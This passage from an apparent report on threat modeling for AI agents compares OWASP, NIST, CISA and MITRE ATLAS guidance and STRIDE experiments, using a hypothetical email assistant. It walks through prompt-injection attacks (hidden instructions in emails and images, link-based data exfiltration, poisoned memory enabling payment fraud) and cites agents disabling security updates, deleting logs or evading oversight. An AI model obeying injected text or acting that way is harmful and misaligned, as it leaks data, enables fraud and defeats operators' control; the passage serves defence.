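Excessive agency means that an application has more functions, permissions or freedom to act than its job requires. It rose because voters thought agents were where damage was occurring, and incidents supported that view. Unbounded consumption, meaning attacks and accidents that increase the cost of using a model, rose further because voters gave more weight to the expense. Supply chain problems fell one place, although Wilson had called the AI supply chain "a dumpster fire of epic proportions" when the previous edition came out, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI*.

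The previous revision had changed which threats were on the list. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that the 2025 edition dropped model theft and added system prompt leakage and vector and embedding weaknesses. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and applications use them to find relevant passages in a store of documents. More products became exposed to these weaknesses as they began to search documents this way. A team that compared only the headings would miss that OWASP still covers model theft under unbounded consumption, which includes attackers who clone a model by querying it.

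For a team that works through all ten entries, the changes of scope matter more than the new order. Prompt injection now covers instructions hidden in images or audio, and poisoning covers sabotage of the further training that a firm gives a model it has bought. A broader entry replaces system prompt leakage, which concerned the developer's standing instructions to the model. The new entry covers everything the model reads that the user doesn't see, such as tool descriptions and passages of internal policy. OWASP could have listed some of these as new threats but broadened old ones instead. This keeps the list short, but a team with last year's list may not realize it is out of date.

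A team could also use the rings to come up with threats specific to its own system. With three entry points, four amplifiers and three impacts, it could form 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 chains and ask how each might happen there. For example, "supply chain, excessive agency, unbounded consumption" might lead the team to think of an add-on that makes the assistant search the same documents all night. Several chains will make little sense, but the exercise would still make people combine known threats, which they have no reason to do when reading the ranking. Combining familiar ideas is one of Boden's three kinds of creativity.

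### The lists applied to the email assistant

The table takes the entries of the 2026 LLM list in order and compares the results with the 46 questions from the STRIDE chart.

| Entry | A threat to the email assistant | Would the 46 questions have led to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A photograph of a delivery note contains an instruction to the agent | Only to a heading: elevation of privilege at the agent |
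| Sensitive information disclosure | A reply to one customer includes another customer's terms | Yes |
| Excessive agency | The agent can write to any address, though its job is to answer people who have written in | No |
| Supply chain | A ready-made add-on for reading attachments copies them to its maker | No, the diagram has no add-on |
| Data and model poisoning | The firm trains the model further on old correspondence, some of it from a fraudster | No, the diagram shows only the running system |
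| Unbounded consumption | One short email sets off hours of paid searching | Yes, as denial of service |
| Misinformation | The agent promises a delivery date that it made up | No |
| Hidden context exposure | A customer gets the agent to reveal the largest discount its instructions allow | Only to a heading: information disclosure at the agent |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | A search returns passages from files that the employee has no right to open | Yes |
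| Improper output handling | A summary contains a link that sends figures to an outsider | Only to a heading: information disclosure on the flow to the employee |

Three of the ten entries repeat threats the engineer had already found with the chart, and four are new. The other three supply what she didn't know when she reached the right heading but had nothing to put under it.

The last row shows how much difference that makes. The flow that carries summaries to the employee can leak data, though few people would expect it to, since it crosses no trust boundary and the employee is entitled to read the summaries. Suppose an injected instruction makes the agent include a picture in its summary, and the picture's address points to an outsider's server and contains last year's prices. The program that displays the summary fetches the picture automatically, which sends the address, prices included,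 to the outsider without a click from the employee. The 2026 edition mentions programs that fetch outside material in this way. An engineer could have worked out the leak from knowledge of web pages, but she would have needed a reason to look at that flow for more than a minute.

The approval check on the mail tool would not help here either, because no message leaves through that tool. It would help with an example from *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026). An outsider hides a request in an email thread, and when an employee later asks for a summary of the thread, the agent sends earlier messages and attachments to the outsider. If the tool had required the employee to approve the text and recipient, the employee would at least have had a chance to refuse.

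Some entries on the agentic list don't apply to the assistant. For example, the team can set aside unexpected code execution once it has confirmed that the assistant runs no code of its own. Memory poisoning repeats a threat from the STRIDE table. The most useful addition is human-agent trust exploitation, in which people approve something harmful because an agent has presented it convincingly. Sotiropoulos imagines an assistant that relies on a poisoned note in its memory and tells a finance worker that a supplier payment complies with policy. The worker then approves the payment, which is fraudulent.

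This is almost exactly the case of the changed bank details that got past the approval check. A team that read the entries on memory poisoning and misplaced trust together could have found the attack without drawing the memory as a channel for commands. It might then have required an employee to confirm new bank details by telephone, using a number that did not come from the email.

The LLM list leaves out some threats found with STRIDE, such as an employee who denies approving a reply or another program that sends commands to the mail tool. These are ordinary security problems of the kind OWASP covers elsewhere, but a firm that replaced its usual threat modeling with an AI top ten would miss them.

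OWASP's entry on sensitive information disclosure prompts the team to look for confidential material, but recognising it can also require knowledge of the firm's own affairs. Suppose the firm is quietly negotiating to buy a competitor. A two-line reply confirming Thursday's meeting with the competitor's lawyer would reveal the negotiation if it went to the wrong person, even though it quotes no confidential document and contains nothing a filter would recognise. Only someone who knows about the negotiation can say that the meeting time is confidential this month, and that person may not be allowed to tell the team.

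The entry on misinformation has the same gap. An invented delivery date may cost the firm nothing with most customers, but it could mean a large penalty with the one whose contract has a late-delivery clause. The advice on excessive agency, to remove unnecessary permissions, is sound, but following it requires knowing which permissions the sales staff use on the last day of the quarter. A list of general threats can't contain such facts, however long it is.

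### When a top ten becomes a checklist

OWASP's project leads restrict its best-known list, the LLM list, to risks from a model that is a component of an application. They refer readers to the agentic list once the model has tools to call, a memory between sessions and effects on other systems. The email assistant has all three, so a firm that used only the LLM list would not have followed OWASP's guidance. According to Invicti, the leads also state that neither list is complete on its own.

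The usual complaint about top ten lists is that people tick off the entries and stop thinking. One open-source developer in Kaur and colleagues' study had seen people do this with formal frameworks. A team could accurately write "filter installed" beside prompt injection and move on without considering what the agent could do when a message got through the filter.

Parts of OWASP's programme make this more likely. The 2026 edition has an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, and Invicti recommends it to compliance teams. Sotiropoulos and colleagues launched the agentic list together with an "Adoption Challenge" that offers organisations recognition and certification. Mappings save much tedious work, and certificates may persuade managers to pay for it. But under both, a firm benefits from showing that it has dealt with the ten named items and gains nothing more by finding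 an eleventh.

OWASP answers the complaint only indirectly. Sotiropoulos presents the agentic top ten as a "compass" that helps people focus, backed by the taxonomy and the threat modeling guides, and he warns teams not to assume that assurance is "one and done". On this view, a firm that only ticks boxes is misusing the list. That is fair, but short lists are popular because they are short, and people who choose one for that reason are unlikely to go on to read the guides.

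The 2026 edition opens with a better answer. The leads tell readers to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool, and to build the surrounding system so that "nothing important breaks" when somebody fools it. This gives a team some protection from attacks that are on no list, as blocking a hazard does in STPA.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, agrees with the principle but expects people to misread it. He told ReversingLabs that most security professionals who hear "contain the damage" will add another gate or approval step, and that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because the agent generates it anew each time. He would rather give agents more freedom to notice and repair their own failures. His objection to approval steps is somewhat persuasive for an agent that writes and runs programs, because its possible actions have no obvious limit.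 It is less persuasive for the email assistant, which has one consequential command. A firm can require approval for every "send message" without predicting what the agent will write, and if the agent emails a price list to a competitor, it can't undo that, however much freedom it has.

Containment also depends on knowing what is important. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that sells login software, told ReversingLabs that a breach becomes "a log entry" if a fooled agent can reach only one record instead of the whole database. For the email assistant, that would mean access to only the documents it needs to answer each message. Someone at the firm would have to decide which documents those are for each kind of enquiry, and update that decision as customers and contracts change.

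## What NIST and CISA ask for and what they leave to the team

In the United States, most government guidance on threat modeling for AI systems comes from NIST and CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which advises organisations on defending their computer systems. Nearly all of the guidance is voluntary for private companies. Those that follow it get a shared vocabulary, a plain instruction to do threat modeling, and several good lists of places to look for threats.

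### Moving a known threat along NIST's axes

NIST's 2025 taxonomy sorts attacks on machine learning by the stage of the system's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge. For generative models, like the one in the email assistant, it has four goals:

- availability breakdown, which stops the system from working properly for its users
- integrity violation, which makes it produce wrong output or take wrong actions
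- privacy compromise, which extracts data or details of the model
- misuse enablement, which gets around the owner's restrictions so that the system helps with something harmful

The taxonomy also lists four attacker capabilities. Training data control lets an attacker add or change examples that the model learns from, and model control lets him alter the model itself. Query access lets him send inputs and see the outputs. Resource control lets him change material the model reads while running, such as a web page, which makes indirect prompt injection possible. The attacker may have full, partial or no knowledge of the model, and may attack during training or after deployment.

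NIST mainly aimed to create a common language, but a team can also use these axes to look for threats. The team takes a threat it already knows, changes its value on one axis and considers whether the result could happen. Each threat has three other possible goals, three other capabilities, two other levels of knowledge and one other stage, which makes 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 9 variants to check. That is much less work than checking all 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 96 combinations, many of which make no sense.

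Suppose the team starts with the hidden line that gets the assistant to attach the price list to its reply. This attack is a privacy compromise through resource control. It happens after deployment and requires no special knowledge of the model. The table varies the attacker's goal and adds a column for query access.

| Attacker's goal | Query access: he writes in and uses the reply | Resource control: he plants text for the agent to find |
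|---|---|---|
| Availability breakdown | A flood of long emails uses up the budget for the model | A brochure in the company documents makes the agent abandon any search that returns it |
| Integrity violation | A customer argues the agent into a discount that doesn't exist | An email changes a supplier's bank details in the agent's memory |
| Privacy compromise | A customer gets the agent to reveal the largest discount its instructions allow | A hidden line gets the price list attached to a reply |
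| Misuse enablement | A stranger obtains a letter from the firm's address that he can use to cheat other people | A planted line puts a fraudulent link into replies to other customers |

The stranger's letter is the sort of threat a team skips, because the firm doesn't lose the money. He writes as a customer and asks the firm to confirm that it now uses the bank account he lists. The agent thanks him and repeats the details. The employee sees a polite acknowledgement and approves it, so the mail tool's approval check works as designed but doesn't stop the fraud. The stranger now has a genuine message from the firm containing his own account number, and he forwards it to the firm's customers.

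Varying what the attacker is assumed to know can also reveal threats. A firm may plan to catch injection by watching for repeated failed attempts. But if its assistant uses a model that anyone can download, an attacker can test injections on his own copy until one works. The firm then receives a single email, with no earlier failures to detect.

The method has the same weakness as Intel's grid, because someone who knew the attacks chose the labels. Researchers had demonstrated indirect prompt injection before NIST added resource control to its taxonomy. An engineer in 2021 with only the older labels would have had fewer neighbours to check.

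### Where NIST asks for threat modeling

In January, NIST (2026) presented a list of AI security work that includes the 2025 taxonomy and several documents that tell organisations to look for threats. The broadest is the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, whose four functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Map covers the early work, in which the team writes down what the system is for, who will use it, what assumptions it depends on, which parts came from other companies and how it could affect people inside and outside the organisation. NIST wants people from several disciplines to take part, and expects the result to inform a decision on whether to build or deploy the system.

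For the email assistant, Map gives the team a good reason to invite the salesperson who knows about the two prices and the lawyer who knows what counts as accepting an offer. Under Map, the team also records its assumptions, which is the first half of Coral's exercise, but the second half, noticing that an assumption is false, still depends on who takes part. Map lists past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and comments from outsiders as sources for estimating the likelihood and size of impacts. These are sensible sources, but a new class of threat won't appear in past uses or incident reports.

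The framework's wording may change. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan, in a passage on free speech, called on NIST to remove references to misinformation. A firm should still keep misinformation on its own list of threats, because a made-up delivery date would harm the firm just as much if the framework dropped the term.

The Secure Software Development Framework is more direct. Version 1.1, from 2022, tells software producers to assess the risk to their software with some form of risk modeling, such as threat modeling, attack modeling or mapping the attack surface. It suggests training developers to do this or working with an expert, and examining high-risk parts more closely. A companion profile for generative AI, from 2024, tells producers to include threats specific to AI models, such as poisoned training data, stolen model weights and prompts that cause a denial of service.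 An auditor could check that a team had done this, but a one-page threat model would meet the wording as well as a thorough one. NIST published a draft of version 1.2 in December 2025.

Two newer projects connect AI to security work that organisations already do. One is NIST's *Cyber AI Profile*, which applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. In the preliminary draft, NIST asks reviewers whether the topics are "sufficient to help your organization prioritize cybersecurity outcomes for AI". In May, NIST (2026) showed a road map with a fuller public draft and the final version still to come.

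The other project, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, adapts NIST's large catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI. In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays for uses including single agents and groups of agents, and the January list includes the project as current work. An overlay starts from controls, such as limits on access, so it is most useful for Shostack's third question. A team could also work backwards from those controls. For example, if an overlay restricts who can change an agent's memory, the team can ask what would happen in its own system without that restriction. Several of Thompson and colleagues' experts also started from the remedy.

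### The May 2026 guidance and its five kinds of risk

CISA wrote its first big joint publication on the subject, *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in November 2023. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed it. The guidelines told developers to model the threats to their systems, including the effects on users and society if an AI component "behaves unexpectedly", and to document their decisions. They did not say how to find the threats. Their readers were mostly building applications around models, and few had agents that could send email unsupervised.

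The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre wrote the successor guidance for agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, with CISA, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May and summarised part of its advice as "comprehensive threat modeling". The agencies sort the risks into five categories, and the questions in the last column apply these to the email assistant.

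| Category | What the agencies put in it | A question for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Agents with more access than they need, or with stolen identities | Can the agent write to inboxes other than that of the employee it serves? |
| Design and configuration | Unsafe choices in setting up the system, such as checking permissions only at the start | An employee has moved to another department. Does the agent still search her old files? |
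| Behaviour | Agents that misread a goal, take shortcuts, deceive or obey an attacker | Told to keep the number of unanswered emails low, will the agent send empty replies? |
| Structural | Failures that spread between agents, tools and data | Can a date the agent guessed in March come back from its memory as a fact in May? |
| Accountability | Actions that nobody can trace or explain | A customer received the wrong price. Can anyone tell whether it came from a document, a note or the model? |

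The agencies' examples are often more useful than their definitions. Under behaviour, they describe an agent whose job is to keep a system running as much as possible. It switches off security updates because they require a restart. No attacker is involved, and the agent has met its target. A team that imagined a similar case in its own business would soon think of the empty replies.

The categories overlap. In one scenario under behaviour, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to, even though the request came from outside the privileged group. This is at least as much a privilege problem as a behaviour problem. Overlap does little harm when a team is looking for threats, and Hernan and colleagues told teams not to worry about it under STRIDE. It would matter if someone counted threats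 by category to decide where to spend money.

The main advantage over STRIDE is that behaviour, structure and accountability give a team reasons to look for problems even when nobody is attacking. The main drawback is that the five categories are less precise about where to look. STRIDE gave the firm 46 questions, each about one part of its diagram. The five categories apply to the whole system at once, so two teams could both claim to have considered structural risk after examining quite different things.

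### ATLAS, and threat modeling in one bullet point

The document has more than a hundred recommendations, but very little of it is about threat modeling itself. The agencies tell organisations to "perform realistic threat modelling" with current taxonomies of risks to agents, and name OWASP's GenAI project and MITRE ATLAS. They do not explain what makes a threat model realistic.

ATLAS is a public catalogue of the ways in which people attack AI systems. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary networks. The headings are tactics, meaning what an attacker is trying to achieve at a given step, and under each tactic are techniques for achieving it. Case studies based on real incidents and on researchers' demonstrations show how techniques follow one another. OWASP's top tens name classes of threat, and ATLAS adds the order of events. Here is the fraud with the changed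 bank details, set out under six of its tactics:

| Tactic | Step in the attack |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | The attacker learns from the firm's website who supplies it |
| Resource development | He registers an address that resembles the supplier's and writes the injected instruction |
| Initial access | His email reaches the agent |
| Execution | The model obeys the instruction |
| Persistence | The false account number stays in the agent's memory |
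| Impact | Weeks later, an employee approves a payment to it |

A team that thinks only about execution will buy a filter, but the table shows five more places to interrupt the attack. The persistence row is the most useful because it could lead the team to delete notes that came from outsiders' emails, or to label them so that the agent can't present them as the firm's own records. ATLAS covers only attacks that someone has already carried out or demonstrated, and the deletion of Summer Yue's emails doesn't fit under any attacker's tactic.

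The agencies put the advice about OWASP and ATLAS in their chapter on deployment, addressed to vendors and operators. Most practitioners would want it earlier, but a firm that buys its assistant makes most of its own decisions, such as which documents to connect, at deployment. An appendix lists separate threat modeling, using ATT&CK and OWASP's list for web applications, among the prerequisites for development. A firm that did both would avoid the mistake of replacing its usual threat modeling with a top-ten list of AI risks.

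### What the agencies admit the catalogues miss

The guidance recommends existing catalogues and industry reports, but near the end the agencies warn that the catalogues focus on language models and the reports on misuse of platforms. They conclude that "some attack vectors unique to agentic AI may not be fully captured".

The agencies' evidence was already a little out of date. They cite OWASP's 2025 list for language models, but OWASP had published its agentic top ten in December 2025, and the agencies list it as further reading. MITRE had also added techniques specific to agents, such as poisoning an agent's memory, to ATLAS in late 2025. The warning is probably still right, because Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt found failures missing from an OWASP taxonomy that was written for agents from the start.

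One of the two remedies the agencies offer is more sharing. They say organisations should work with AI developers and governments to compile information on threats and agree on common taxonomies. This spreads knowledge of an attack faster, so fewer firms are unprepared for it, but some firm still has to encounter the attack first.

The other is STPA. The agencies argue that security problems in agents often come from interactions between parts, so analyzing one part at a time will miss them. They recommend STPA and its security version, STPA-Sec, both for systems that haven't been built yet and for running ones. For past incidents, they recommend a related method, CAST (Causal Analysis using System Theory), which looks for causes across the whole system, not only in the component or person that failed.

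The security agencies of five countries have endorsed STPA, a method that asks people to think of causes for themselves. This support for organised imagination is welcome, but the agencies cite no comparison in which STPA found more than a catalogue did. They also address the recommendation to "security practitioners and researchers" under the heading of future risks, while they include catalogues in their advice for deployment today. A busy operator could easily assume STPA is someone else's job. The control structure for the email assistant took only 12 questions, so a small firm could do at least the first part of an STPA before it deploys anything.

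The conclusion advises organisations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" until standards and evaluation methods mature, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. The introduction goes further, advising them to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out the email assistant as designed, because it reads confidential price lists and writes to customers in the firm's name. The firm could remove the assistant's access to the price lists, or decide that the convenience justifies departing from the advice.

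If it goes ahead, some of the recommendations are specific enough to act on:

- The designers or operators decide which actions need a person's approval, and the agent has no say in it.
- Agents can't write to the logs that record what they did.
- The firm classifies each action by its impact, its likelihood and how easily someone can reverse it.

The first of these fixes the problem that STPA found, where the model alone decided whether an employee had approved a draft. The third is harder to apply to email because a sent message can't be taken back, but the mail tool could hold each approved message for ten minutes, so that someone could cancel it during the time they are likely to notice a mistake. Some of the other advice is weaker. The agencies say that agents should consider how far to trust each source of data when making decisions, but this relies on the judgment of the same component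 that an injection has just manipulated.

### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026 three US agencies (CISA, NIST and the NSA) issued joint guidance under the title *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. It adds that the practices "may also apply to deployers".

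In the title of these practices, "super intelligence" means AI, not machines cleverer than people. An executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to use the new term in official communications, and MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reports that the term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. Older documents can keep the old term.

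They define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the explicit or implicit limits its operator set on the task, or the operator's ability to oversee it. The false homicide tip fits this definition because it broke a limit that the model's instructions had left implicit. They also define a near-miss as an event that did not become an incident but foreseeably could have.

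An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. Actions that result from prompt injection count as instructed, so the agencies don't treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. They distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's system without being told to.

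For most of its history, security guidance had no name for harm that a working system does on its own initiative. The term "control incident" provides one, and a team is more likely to look for something that has a name. But whether an incident fits the definition depends on its cause. In the STPA of the email assistant, an unapproved message had four possible causes, and only one, a sentence in a stranger's email, involved an attacker. If the message did enough damage, it would count as a control incident unless that sentence had caused it. The message in the outbox would look the same in every case, so the firm would have to investigate before it knew which kind of incident it had.

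The distinction will probably last. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering splitting its updated incident-response guide into two parts, one for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. This split suits responders, who call different people in each case. Threat modellers should not divide their work this way, because a single safeguard on the mail tool dealt with all four causes.

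Several of the practices concern finding threats. NIST, NSA and CISA tell organisations to map the channels through which an agent could communicate without permission or keep itself running, and to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They want people and AI systems to attack the controls before anyone relies on them. They ask for a policy that sets out responses to "defined scenarios", which someone has to define. They also call for drills, which work only as well as the situations the organisers invent.

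The later practices help a team learn from what it failed to foresee. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a law firm's summary in National Law Review, lists among them replaying the agent's steps after an incident to verify that the strengthened controls would have caught it, and voluntarily sharing near-misses with the government. If enough organisations shared near-misses, the compilers of catalogues could learn of a new class of threat before it did serious damage.

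### The people on the other end

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* argues that the October practices leave out the organisations that agents harm. The writer is co-founder and chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security vendor, and so has a commercial interest in companies monitoring agents more closely. According to the article, about half of the incidents that AI companies had disclosed since July reached an outside party. None of the affected organisations it lists was training or evaluating an agent at the time, so they are outside the main audience for the practices.

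The charge is partly unfair, because the document does cover outsiders. Under Practice 2.3, organisations should set up channels through which affected outsiders can report an incident, and Practice 8 is about coordinating with affected parties. According to the National Law Review's summary, this includes telling third parties whose systems an agent exploited on its way to another target. But the document treats outsiders as people for someone else to contact and gives them no advice on what to prepare.

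The critic's better argument is that slow notification can leave victims little time to preserve evidence. One AI company took 84 days to notify the Australian government of a breach, and the article gives 90 days as a typical period for keeping logs. A victim in that position would have six days to save its oldest logs. The critic also points out that the practices tell AI companies to monitor the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts on other people's systems. Those are often all an affected company can see.

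The way NIST gathered comments may explain the emphasis. ExecutiveGov reports that members of a task group in NIST's AI consortium gave feedback on the practices, and MeriTalk describes that group as a forum for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents. People tend to foresee the problems they will face themselves. A hospital or police force with no agents of its own might well have wanted to know how to recognise an AI agent, if it had been asked to comment.

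The firm with the email assistant has the same blind spot in reverse. Its data flow diagram shows the correspondent as an outside party, which the team has pictured as a customer or a criminal. The correspondent could also be another company's agent that has strayed from its task and, with no malicious intent, sends four hundred emails in a night. None of the questions about the firm's own agent would lead the team to this threat, which even a firm that used no AI would face.

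### Who looks, how, and when they can stop

The documents use terms somewhat differently. Prompt injection is an attack in NIST's taxonomy, an inherited weakness and a behaviour risk in the May guidance, and a form of instruction in the October practices. Each usage is clear in its own document, but a firm that works from more than one should write down which it is using. Still, an engineer who knows these terms can list far more threats under a STRIDE heading than one who doesn't.

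Threat modeling is also less optional than the word "voluntary" suggests. The National Law Review expects the October practices to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. If they do, a company that had never looked for threats might have trouble defending itself in court. A lawyer can show that a threat model exists much more easily than that it is good, so this pressure will push teams to produce documents rather than think carefully about threats, unless managers ask for both.

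None of the agencies specifies who should imagine the threats. The Map function calls for several disciplines, and the May guidance organizes its chapters by whether the reader develops, sells or operates agents. A small firm could meet both descriptions with a meeting in which the engineer suggests all the threats and everyone else agrees. None of the guidance requires participants to write down their own answers first, or requires the team to include someone who knows the customers well enough to say which mistakes would make them leave.

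The agencies recommend catalogues and STPA without explaining how to divide the work between them. For the email assistant, a team could reasonably draw the control structure first and then use the catalogues to check for known attacks. Starting with the catalogues would be quicker, but people who have just read a list of threats may find it harder to think of others. This is a guess that an experiment could test.

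The October practices and the May guidance differ on when to stop assessing threats. The October practices call for a risk assessment before a training run, evaluation or deployment, and the National Law Review's summary says that this work should begin only when the organisation's leaders are satisfied with the risk. The May guidance calls for organisations to keep assessing agents against threat models that change. Leaders can be satisfied only about the threats they have been shown, and continuous assessment has no end. A firm could set its own rule for when to repeat the exercise, such as whenever the assistant gets a new tool, model or source of documents, and after every near-miss.

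Any such rule will sometimes stop the search too early. Following the advice to assume unexpected behaviour reduces the harm when this happens. If the mail tool holds messages for ten minutes and the agent can reach only the documents for the current enquiry, a threat the team never thought of can do less damage.

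## Experiments on whether methods and lists find more threats

Government agencies recommend catalogues and STPA without citing a test of either. Researchers have tested a few ways of finding threats, mostly STRIDE and mostly with students. In the usual study, several teams get the same description of a system, and the researchers mark each threat a team reports as valid or not. Precision is the share of a team's reported threats that are valid. Recall is the share of the threats on a reference list that the team reported.

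### STRIDE in the hands of students

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 final-year master's students in computer science apply STRIDE to a newspaper's digital publishing system. The students had three lectures, about 50 pages of documentation and a catalogue of 12 threat trees, which break the STRIDE categories into specific threats. They began in a four-hour lab and had about ten days to finish.

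In the first two years of the study, 41 students in ten teams analysed a version of the system with no security mechanisms. In the third year, 16 students in four teams added login and permission controls to the system before analysing it.

| Average per team | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Valid threats per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Recall | 0.36 | 0.31 |

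The hourly rate for the first two years leaves out the time students spent writing up the threats. Including that time would halve the rate. Four teams are too few to prove much, but in both columns most of the threats the students reported were correct, and they missed about two thirds of the threats they could have reported.

The threats that the students missed were in the threat trees they had been told to use, so the low recall doesn't show a failure of imagination. Scandariato and colleagues worked out which threats in the trees applied to the system, then counted a threat as missed if a team had not given even one example of it. No particular threat was missed repeatedly. The researchers had the impression that the number of threats overwhelmed people, since denial of service alone had 20 specific threats to consider.

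Results also varied widely around the averages, with one team finding 8 valid threats and another finding 53. The team that found 53 had the smallest diagram, with seven parts, and missed just two threats on its reference list, although it also reported the most invalid threats. Neither the size of the diagram nor the hours worked explained how many valid threats a team found. Teams that rated the search as harder found more, perhaps because they searched more thoroughly. Most students thought STRIDE was easy or of normal difficulty and, in the researchers' view, did not know how much they had missed.

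Everyone in this study used STRIDE, so the study can't show whether STRIDE helped. The closest it comes to a comparison is in the third year, when the teams wrote security requirements both before and after the analysis. Beforehand, every team took a working login for granted, even though they had been asked about it in the assignment. Afterwards, they considered how customers could tell the real service from a fake one, and they wanted sessions to expire and the system to watch for password guessing. These changes are consistent with STRIDE helping, but the students had also spent many more hours with the system by then, and the researchers call these observations preliminary.

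### Part by part or pair by pair

STRIDE has two main versions. An engineer can examine each part of the diagram alone, as in the 46 questions about the email assistant, or examine two connected parts and the flow between them. The second version seems better suited to finding attacks that pass from one part to another. Tuma and Scandariato tested both versions with 110 master's students in 27 teams, who had four hours to analyse a home monitoring system (*Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, 2018).

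| Average per team | Part by part (14 teams) | Pair by pair (13 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid threats | 14.3 | 11.6 |
| Valid threats per hour | 4.35 | 3.27 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Recall | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Only the difference in recall was statistically significant (p = 0.028). If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 3% of the time. But the researchers tested three measures (productivity, precision and recall), and a strict correction for that would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.05 / 3 ≈ 0.017. The result would not meet that threshold, so I would treat it as tentative evidence.

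*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated the test with 45 students, who mostly worked in teams of two and had about two hours. This time the pair-by-pair version produced more valid threats per hour (3.57 against 2.5) and had slightly higher precision (0.43 against 0.40), but neither difference was significant.

Mbaka and Tuma also ran an equivalence test to see whether the data ruled out a difference big enough to matter, which they had set at half a threat per hour for productivity and five percentage points for precision. The data did not rule out differences that large. A failed equivalence test does not show that a difference exists, so the two versions could be equally good, or either could be better, although Mbaka and Tuma conclude that the groups were not equivalent. The replication did not measure recall, so the original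 experiment's one significant result has not been checked.

Results in this field often weaken when experiments are repeated. Mbaka and Tuma describe an earlier pair of experiments that compared a visual and a textual method of risk assessment. In the first, the visual method was more effective for identifying threats. In the replication, the two methods were statistically equivalent in the quality of the threats people identified.

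### A tie that hides twice as many serious threats

The student experiments counted every threat equally, whether trivial or disastrous, but firms care more about some threats than others. To see what difference this makes, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, watched seven experts at a vehicle manufacturer analyse a system for updating a vehicle's control software from a phone.

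Three of the experts used ordinary STRIDE, a "risk-last" method in which the team lists threats before ranking them. The other four used a "risk-first" version called eSTRIDE. They began by marking the most important assets on the diagram and noting what to protect about each, such as its secrecy. They then followed those assets through the system and skipped threats that could not harm them.

According to the abstract, productivity did not differ, but the risk-first team found twice as many high-priority threats. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues later extended the study to a second company, where two teams of three analysed a simulator for testing self-driving components. Productivity again did not differ, and the risk-first team again found more high-priority threats.

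| | First company: STRIDE | First company: eSTRIDE | Second company: STRIDE | Second company: eSTRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority threats | 4 | 8 | 6 | 15 |
| Medium-priority threats | 2 | 1 | 22 | 10 |
| Low-priority threats | 6 | 4 | 12 | 7 |
| **All correct threats** | **12** | **13** | **40** | **32** |
| Correct threats per hour | 3 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 5.6 |

Both statements are true because productivity here means correct threats per hour, whatever their importance. The STRIDE teams had similar productivity because they found more medium- and low-priority threats per hour. Counting only high-priority threats and dividing by each team's total time gives about 1.0 per hour for STRIDE and 1.5 for eSTRIDE at the first company, and 0.9 and 2.6 at the second. Someone who read only the bottom row would think the choice of method made no difference.

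At the first company, the STRIDE team missed four high-priority threats that the eSTRIDE team found. The STRIDE team had examined the relevant places in the diagram, but it failed to think of an attack and wrote a note such as "Repudiation is not a problem." Similarly, the engineer who had never heard of prompt injection reached the elevation-of-privilege cell for the email assistant but couldn't think of an attack. The eSTRIDE team spent longer on how an attack might work, which may have helped more than the order of the steps.

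Each company had only one team per method, so it's hard to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people. Tuma and colleagues suspect that team dynamics caused some of the differences in how the teams worked. The risk-first team at the first company also had an extra member, a trainee, and took more than an hour longer. But at the second company the risk-first team was faster, so extra time can't be the whole explanation.

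Risk-first analysis assumes that serious threats lie close to valuable assets. The analysis of the legal advisory company, which left out prompt injection, relied on a similar assumption. Tuma and colleagues acknowledge the assumption in risk-first analysis and say they saw nothing to contradict it. But if a team traced the email assistant's price list from the company documents to an outsider, the path would not include incoming mail, where an injected instruction enters.

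Staff at the second company knew their system well but had little background in security, and 70–80% of the threats they reported were correct. They were much worse at judging importance. The STRIDE team's priorities matched the researchers' for only 32% of its threats, compared with 73% at the first company, and the researchers lowered the priority of half of them. If other firms are similar, teams with little security background can produce a decent list of threats but need help deciding which are urgent.

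### Whom catalogues helped

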